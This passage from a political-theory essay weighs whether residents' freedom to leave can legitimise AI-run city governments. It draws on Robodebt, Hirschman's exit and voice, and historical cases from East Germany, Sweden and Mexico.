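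Human officials are hard to inspect too. Two clerks can read the same rule differently, and their prejudices go unrecorded. An automated system that links each result to a clause, as Abu Dhabi's is meant to do, can also record every step.

Such a system could also improve exit. Suppose ten cities published their licensing rules and let anyone submit a trial application. Before signing anything, the engineer could test her consultancy in all ten from Chennai and learn within an hour which cities would refuse her and under which clause. Her consent would be better informed than that of newcomers to a traditional bureaucracy, who usually know much less about how it will treat them.

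Even Robodebt offers some support for this view. Because the system made the same mistake in every case, the government could correct the cases together, and in 2020 it decided to reduce to zero all debts based on averaging. If four thousand clerks had each misjudged a hundred people in their own way, the government would have had to reopen every file. But the same uniformity also let one bad formula affect so many people.

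Residents can learn more about how an ordinance was drafted from Kingsland's transcripts than they usually can, because a city manager who drafts a rule by hand leaves no transcript of his thinking. But Spell didn't have to publish the sessions as he went, and residents learned about them only because a reporter asked.

These advantages depend on what the government discloses. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) recommended that departments tell people on their websites when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, and give those affected a clear way to seek review. It also recommended that departments make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An expert who had seen Robodebt's formula could have found the error quickly. If a language model makes the decision, the clause in the refusal letter may not be what produced the result,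 so experts would need to test the system as well as read its rules.

### What people accept in surveys

In a 2020 survey experiment, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich split 572 people into groups that judged European Union decisions made by politicians, by AI, or by both together. People tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of decisions by politicians alone, but thought the existing system, in which politicians decide, gave citizens more of a say.

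Explaining an algorithm's decisions seems to build more trust than making the algorithm accessible. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen found this in experiments published in 2023, which described a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, though the effects differed between the two cases. Posting code online may therefore not be enough to satisfy a city's residents.

People also compare software with the officials they know. Susan Miller and Lael Keiser found some evidence that Black Americans viewed automated traffic enforcement more favorably when the police force had few Black officers. Someone who expects unfair treatment from a police officer may reasonably prefer a camera.

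The people in these experiments were judging invented cases and had nothing to lose. More importantly, their answers measure acceptance, which is legitimacy in Weber's sense. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites survey research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang. It found that people saw policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate when the government presented them in proper legal form, even without rights guarantees or independent courts. Fair treatment by the authorities had a larger effect than legal form. If good form can make people accept censorship, their acceptance of an automated permit office doesn't show that it has a right to rule them.

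### Whether exit can replace authors, reasons or review

Abiri proposes that governments provide three things if they want people to accept rule by AI. First, the rules should come from a body that people already recognize as speaking for them, such as a legislature, and people should be able to see that it wrote them. Second, the government should give its reasons in plain language, keep a public log of changes and announce important ones in advance. Third, anyone who disputes a result should get an impartial review by a fixed deadline. If the rule caused the error, the remedy should correct the rule as well as the case. Kingsland's data center ordinance formally came from a representative body, its elected council, but no council member could have given ChatGPT's reasons for it.

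Abiri asks whether people accept power, but the same requirements help with the harder question of whether rulers have a right to it. Under these requirements, residents would know what they are consenting to and have some of the means of resistance that Lazar wants.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) is stricter. It sets out six conditions for any AI system in a governing role, and failing any one of them rules a system out. For instance, people must be able to contest its decisions, and identifiable human institutions must be able to shut it down. Rost has in mind a superintelligence whose reasoning nobody could follow, which is very different from a system that issues permits, but a city could still apply the shutdown test. If the city has dismissed its licensing clerks and can't process applications without the system, its council can switch the system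 off only in theory.

Rost also observes that seemingly separate checks may all depend on the same ability to oversee the system. If only two people in a city understand its licensing software, the auditor and the appeals judge will both have to ask them.

Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, also argues for exit. Stanger wants people to be able to take their history with an AI system to another company, much as they keep a phone number when they change carriers. Stanger argues that this turns other principles of good governance into rights, because "a person who can leave is a citizen". The argument works well for AI providers because users can switch without giving up their home or job, which residents who change cities usually can't do. Stanger also treats exit as an addition to local control and public rules, and doesn't suggest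 that it could replace them.

Being free to exit can't replace knowing who wrote the rules. The engineer can move to a city whose rules she likes, but moving there doesn't make her one of their authors. If nobody knows who wrote a rule, she also can't tell whether the next city bought it from the same supplier.

Exit also can't replace reasons, because people need reasons to use exit sensibly. If the system refuses a resident a license without explaining why, she can't tell whether another city would refuse it too, or whether she could fix the problem by correcting a date. Competition might encourage cities to give reasons, but only if newcomers ask about refusals before they move.

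Exit comes closest to replacing review when a decision affects what someone wants to do next. If one city refuses the engineer a license and another nearby would grant it next week, moving may be quicker than an appeal, at least while she has few ties to the first city. Moving would not have helped the Australian student, who needed somebody to cancel a debt for a year that was already over.

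## What leaving does to political voice

Complaints and court cases eventually ended Robodebt, and complaints persuaded Kingsland's council to rescind its ordinance. Both corrections depended on people who stayed and objected. If such people can easily leave, a government may hear less about its mistakes, or it may listen more carefully because it wants them to stay.

### The Nigerian railways

In the 1960s Albert Hirschman wondered why Nigeria's state railway was so bad. It carried peanuts from the north to ports some 800 miles away, a distance over which trains should easily beat trucks, yet it kept losing business to them. Economists normally expect a company that loses customers to improve. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman gave two reasons why the railway didn't. The government covered its losses, so it could survive without those customers. And the shippers who cared most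 about late or missing cargo had switched to trucks instead of pestering managers and ministers until the trains improved.

Hirschman saw that worse quality can drive away the most eager buyers, whereas higher prices usually drive away the least eager. The most eager leave because they notice the decline soonest and will pay for something better. They are often also the best at complaining. By "loyalty" he meant the attachment that makes people stay and try to fix something they could leave.

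Suppose 30 of a city's 1,000 residents will go to meetings and hire lawyers if the water gets worse, and the managers repair the pipes whenever at least 20 people do this. If nobody can leave, all 30 complain and the managers act. If 15 of them can afford to move to the next city and do so, only 15 complain, and the pipes stay broken. The city has lost only 1.5 percent of its residents, too few to hurt its budget much, but they were half of the people who would have complained.

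A ruler may be glad to see his critics go. Hirschman noted that Latin American governments often encouraged opponents to go into exile, and he thought the region's generous right of asylum was almost a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". In 1980 Cuba let about 125,000 people leave by boat from the port of Mariel. According to the Cato Institute, this outlet for discontent arguably strengthened the regime. Emigrants can sometimes keep up the pressure from abroad, as Mexicans in the United States did when they helped end one party's long rule at home. But a ruler may prefer to lose the engineer's fees rather than put up with her petitions, and in that case the discipline argument fails.

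Hirschman left Germany as a young man after Hitler took power. Heins (2020) quotes him saying that the book's true origin may be "a carefully repressed sense of guilt" about the weakened Jewish community that he and other young emigrants left behind. Hirschman added that by then nobody could have used voice effectively, whether they left or stayed.

### Complaints from people who can leave

Hirschman also thought that people who can leave are less willing to complain, but that their complaints carry more weight. Sometimes they don't need to complain. The political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder give the example of the Wallenberg family, which controlled about 40 percent of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, because the family could take its money abroad. A Swedish nurse could also have moved abroad, but no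 government would have changed its tax policy to keep her.

Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, was wary of the influence people gain from being able to leave. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu had hoped that kings would govern better once merchants could move their wealth abroad through bills of exchange. By the 1970s, Hirschman observed, rich people in many countries were threatening to move their wealth abroad to block taxes and social reforms. Exit can therefore give some residents more political voice at the expense of others.

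He also suggested that emigration may have helped to spread the vote. Before the First World War, many European states let more people vote while millions were leaving for America. Rulers may have thought it safer to give the vote to those who remained because so many anarchists and socialists had left, though this is speculation.

### East Germany in 1989

East Germany seemed to fit Hirschman's original theory well. Roughly three million people left before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Afterwards the government expelled some critics to West Germany and let the West German government buy the freedom of others, so the opposition kept losing its leaders.

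In 1989 East Germans left and protested at the same time. Hungary began to take down its border fence with Austria in May, and in September it let East Germans cross freely. Tens of thousands did. In Leipzig, people who wanted to leave marched with the slogan "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman 1993) reports that activists later told Hirschman the second slogan also meant "You won't get rid of us". About 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on October 9, and the Wall opened a month later.

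The departures probably encouraged protest because everyone could see them. In a dictatorship, people hide their discontent, so each may think that few others share it. When colleagues and doctors left for the West within weeks, those who remained learned how many others were unhappy, and that the government could no longer stop them from leaving. Hirschman credited the Leipzig sociologist Detlef Pollack with pointing out that these events contradicted Hirschman's model to the extent that it treated exit and voice as rivals.

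Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim later compared East German districts and found that departures encouraged protest up to a point. Protest weakened where too many people had left, presumably because those who stayed had lost the friends they would have marched with.

East Germany is a poor guide to how leaving affects political voice in a city like Abu Dhabi. If most residents are foreigners on temporary permits, neighbors come and go all the time, so people can't infer anything about the government from another departure.

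### Sweden and Mexico

Comparing places with high and low emigration can't settle whether leaving strengthens or weakens voice, because a bad government can cause both emigration and protest. Karadja and Prawitz (2019), in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, used the weather to avoid this problem. About 1.3 million Swedes emigrated between 1860 and 1920, equal to a quarter of the average population, and most went to the United States. Unusual frosts between 1864 and 1867 ruined harvests and started the first wave. Frost drove out more people in places close to Gothenburg or Malmö, the two main emigration ports, and friends and relatives followed them for decades.

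The two economists therefore compared about 2,400 municipalities, using only the extra emigration that came from having both frost and a nearby port. They controlled for frost and for distance to the ports, since each could affect politics on its own. In their working paper (Karadja and Prawitz 2018), doubling emigration raised membership in unions and the Social Democratic Party by 2.3 percentage points, enough to move an average municipality into the top tenth. Ten percent more emigration raised the left's share of the vote by 1.2 points and turnout by 0.8 points. Doubling emigration also raised local welfare spending in 1919 by about 40 percent of the average. Emigration had already raised spending by 1918, when the richest voters could still have 40 votes each.

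Karadja and Prawitz favor the explanation that emigration made it less dangerous to organize. Employers fired, evicted and blacklisted union members, but a worker with a brother in Minnesota had somewhere to go if that happened. It is less likely that the cause was American ideas sent home by emigrants, because membership didn't rise in free churches and temperance lodges, which had strong American links.

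The result is in dispute. Pettersson-Lidbom (2022), in a comment also called *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, finds no relationship after correcting what he sees as errors. His published version, which Stockholm University (2022) summarizes, objects to the original study's control variables, measure of emigration and calculation of uncertainty. The last objection matters because each municipality's frost record comes from the nearest weather station, so neighbors that share a station don't provide independent evidence. Karadja and Prawitz (2020), replying to an earlier version, argue that his method discards most of the useful variation and that their results hold when they compare places with similar frosts. The Swedish study is suggestive, but it isn't strong evidence on its own.

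Emily Sellars, a political scientist at Yale, argues that the chance to emigrate weakens collective action. She set out the theory in a 2019 article and has tested it in Mexico, where villages could petition for land from large estates after the revolution. Landowners attacked petitioners, and many Mexicans went to the United States instead, until the crash of 1929 closed off that option. Sellars (2016) found that land reform in high-emigration areas lagged behind low-emigration areas before 1929, and that the pattern reversed after 1930. Her book extends the evidence to the rest of the century. According to an abstract from the University of Oxford, mobilization and land redistribution rose when migration became harder and fell when it became easier.

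The crash also sent many migrants home, mostly to the areas they had left, so some of the later petitions may have come from returning families who needed land rather than from people who could no longer leave.

A small calculation suggests how Sweden and Mexico could both be right. Suppose a family that joins a petition gains land worth 1,000 if it succeeds, and suffers retaliation worth 400 if it fails. If the chance of success is *p*, the family can expect

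*1,000p − 400(1 − p)*

It joins if this is better than its alternative, which depends on whether it can leave and when.

| The family's options | It joins if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| It cannot leave | 29 percent |
| It can leave now instead of joining, and would gain 500 | 64 percent |
| It would rather stay, but can leave after a failure at a cost of 100 | 9 percent |

An attractive job abroad draws people away from petitioning at home, while a mediocre one gives them a fallback if they are punished for political action. The Mexican petitions took years, and a man couldn't defend one while picking fruit in California. A Swedish worker could join a union first and emigrate if his employer fired him.

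A petition's chance of success also depends on how many neighbors remain. If it needs 60 of a village's 100 families, it can succeed even if 40 refuse. Once 30 families have gone north, it fails if more than ten of the rest refuse, so families who could never leave have less reason to take the risk. In a seminar described in *Seminar Summary* (Frim-Abrams, 2024), Sellars stressed this loss of morale among people who cannot leave.

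The effect on political voice also depends on who loses when people leave. Swedish employers needed workers, and there is some evidence that emigration raised wages. Mexican landowners wanted to keep their land, so some encouraged peasants to emigrate.

Recent evidence from Italy is closer to Mexico's. Massimo Anelli and Giovanni Peri studied the Italians who left after the 2008 recession, using older emigrant networks to predict which towns would lose the most people. Towns with more emigration had fewer politicians who were young, female or university-educated, lower turnout and more votes for established parties. The emigrants were often people who might otherwise have run for office. In Sweden, the effect on unions appeared only from 1900, more than thirty years after the first wave, when a new generation was there to organize.

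### Choice within a democracy

In *Voting with Your Feet*, the political theorist Mark Warren (2011) argues that democracies should make much more use of exit. It can give people who otherwise have little voice a power that is effective and easy to use. A mother with two jobs may never get to a school board meeting, but she can fill in a form to move her son to another school. If enough parents can do this, the school has a reason to ask them what they want. Warren wants governments to guarantee and pay for such choices, for instance with vouchers, so that they aren't only for the rich. He wants them to supplement voting and public debate.

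*Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply to Warren and others, argues that limited choice is unlikely to help. A hospital loses little when one patient leaves and another takes her bed, and most towns have few hospitals to choose from. When leaving is possible but hard, people may also put up with the service because they might leave one day, and never organize. The article therefore predicts that governments will respond best where leaving is almost free or almost impossible, and worst in between. This theory still needs testing. If it is right, a city that makes leaving only slightly easier could treat its residents worse as a result.

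Individual choice also can't settle matters that people share. A woman who moves away from a polluting factory gets cleaner air, but the factory still pollutes the air of everyone who stayed. Residents who leave a district where the police beat suspects don't stop the beatings, and a man who emigrates to avoid conscription doesn't end the war. Even after losing 500 families, a council may not know whether they left over the police, the air or the rent.

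Warren can accept all of this, since he wants voters to keep deciding shared matters. It is a much bigger problem for anyone who would rely on exit alone.

### Officials who listen and officials who refuse

On the night the Berlin Wall opened, a crowd gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of passport control, kept calling his superiors but got no useful orders. At about half past eleven he opened the gate, whereas software that let through only people with valid exit permits would have kept it shut.

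Officials use the same freedom in less dramatic ways. A clerk who hears one complaint from twenty applicants can tell her manager that a rule isn't working, overlook a missing date, or call a reporter. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked on compliance for the department that ran Robodebt, warned its head about the false debts. Her superiors didn't stop the scheme, but she later testified to the inquiry about the errors she had seen from inside. When a system completes 96 percent of requests without staff, as Abu Dhabi reports, few people are left to notice such problems.

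Discretion can also do great harm. For decades, registrars in the American South used theirs to keep Black citizens from voting, and software that applied the written qualifications equally would often have treated those citizens better. So it would be a mistake to keep every clerk for the sake of the few who might refuse a bad order. A city could instead require a named official to approve the decisions that hurt people most, such as deportations, evictions and travel bans, and make it hard to dismiss that official for refusing. Developers could also train an AI system to refuse some orders, but whoever controlled the training would choose which ones.

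### Complaints that AI collects

AI could take many more complaints than officials do, at any hour and in many languages. It could compare thousands of them and report, for example, that 500 people object to the rule against running a business at home. A ruler who wants to govern well would learn a lot from this.

Research on China suggests why rulers answer complaints. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help in obtaining welfare to 2,103 county governments, and about a third replied. Requests that hinted at collective action, or at a report to higher officials, got replies 8 to 10 percentage points more often. Gary King, Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might lead people to act together. Officials in these studies paid most attention to what residents might do together. A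 system that handles each complaint separately could therefore satisfy many people while removing officials' main reason to listen to them.

Delay can have a similar effect. Using records of more than 4,000 Mexican land petitions from 1915 to 1991, Sellars (2025) argues in *Demobilization Through Inaction* that villagers had less reason to protest when the authorities kept their petitions open, because they could still hope the official process would work. An app could do this to millions of people at almost no cost by telling them that their complaints are "under review".

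Better information may even make rulers less willing to share power. *Taking Voice Seriously* describes research by Ali Ahmed and David Stasavage on early agricultural societies, where rulers were more likely to set up councils if the land varied so much that they couldn't tell how much tax farmers could bear. A ruler who can use an AI system to learn what people will tolerate has less need of a council.

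Complaints bind a government only if ignoring them has consequences. Abu Dhabi's streetlight reports, which stay open until the resident confirms the repair, are a small version of this. A city could extend the idea to rules. It could publish the number of complaints about each rule, so that the 500 people who want to work at home could find one another. If 1,000 residents objected to a rule, an elected council would have to vote on it within 60 days, or the rule would lapse.

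AI can also write a thousand fake complaints in a minute, so the city would have to check that each one came from a real resident. But a foreigner who has to give her name may worry that complaining will put her permit at risk. An independent body could verify complainants and keep their names from the government.

All of this fails if the ruler can change the software, dismiss the council or order the independent body to hand over its list. A deadline in an app binds him only if someone else, such as a court or the voters, can enforce it.

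### Exit with and without a vote

In a 2009 post on Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling imagined a state called Liberista!, which would lease compounds around the world and run them like a hotel chain. Citizens would pay an annual fee and could make suggestions and complaints, but like hotel guests, they would have no right to vote. Kling wrote that he would join if there were a compound near his home, but that he wouldn't move even to Virginia, because his wife was looking after her mother in Baltimore.

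Hotel guests can do without a vote because they usually have a home elsewhere and stay for a few nights. But Kling's reason for not moving would also apply to a compound resident whose mother lived nearby. She would have to accept whatever the managers decided, as long as it was better than leaving her mother.

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* helps explain what a vote would add. In the model, a leader can prevent departures by offering better policies, and voice gives members a share of what both sides gain when nobody leaves. Suppose a ruler gains 3,000 a year from the engineer's presence, and she will leave unless he improves her terms by 1,000. If she can only leave, he offers her 1,000, the minimum that will make her stay, and keeps the other 2,000. If she also has a say and they split the remaining 2,000 equally, her total rises to 2,000.

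But a vote doesn't protect everyone. Suppose a city of 10,000 adults has a night clinic that costs 600,000 a year. It is worth 300 a year to each of 4,000 residents and nothing to the rest, and moving would cost each resident the equivalent of 1,000 a year. A private operator constrained only by the risk of residents leaving can close the clinic and keep the money, because nobody will move to avoid losing 300. If residents could vote on the closure, the other 6,000 would have no reason to allow it. But if the savings went to everyone as a tax cut of 60, those 6,000 would gain, and they could outvote the 4,000. Each of the 4,000 would then lose a net 240, which is still too little to make them move. If moving cost only 200, they could credibly threaten to take their taxes elsewhere, and the majority would have to reconsider.

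Voters can also influence how a government responds to departures. In the late 1950s, about 15 of every 1,000 Irish residents emigrated each year. Emigration became an issue in a parliamentary election, and in 1958 Ireland adopted a plan to develop the economy so that people would stay. Fewer left in the 1960s, although Hirschman points out that Britain's economy was also absorbing fewer of them. East Germany also feared losing its residents, and it built the Wall. The two countries differed in many other ways, including the presence of Soviet troops in East Germany. But a ruler who doesn't need votes can stop people from leaving, which takes away the only power they had.

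Offering both exit and votes also has a drawback, because people who expect to leave may not bother to vote. wyclif suspects that people who see moving as their way of voting will care less about the ballot. Andrew Hall and Jesse Yoder found that people in Ohio and North Carolina voted more in local elections after buying a home. The main reason may be that owners have property to protect, but they also can't leave as easily as they could when they rented.

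In the imaginary city where the clerks lose files, the engineer would get her vote after five years, about when she had settled and leaving had become hard. In Abu Dhabi, leaving would become just as hard, but she would still have no vote.
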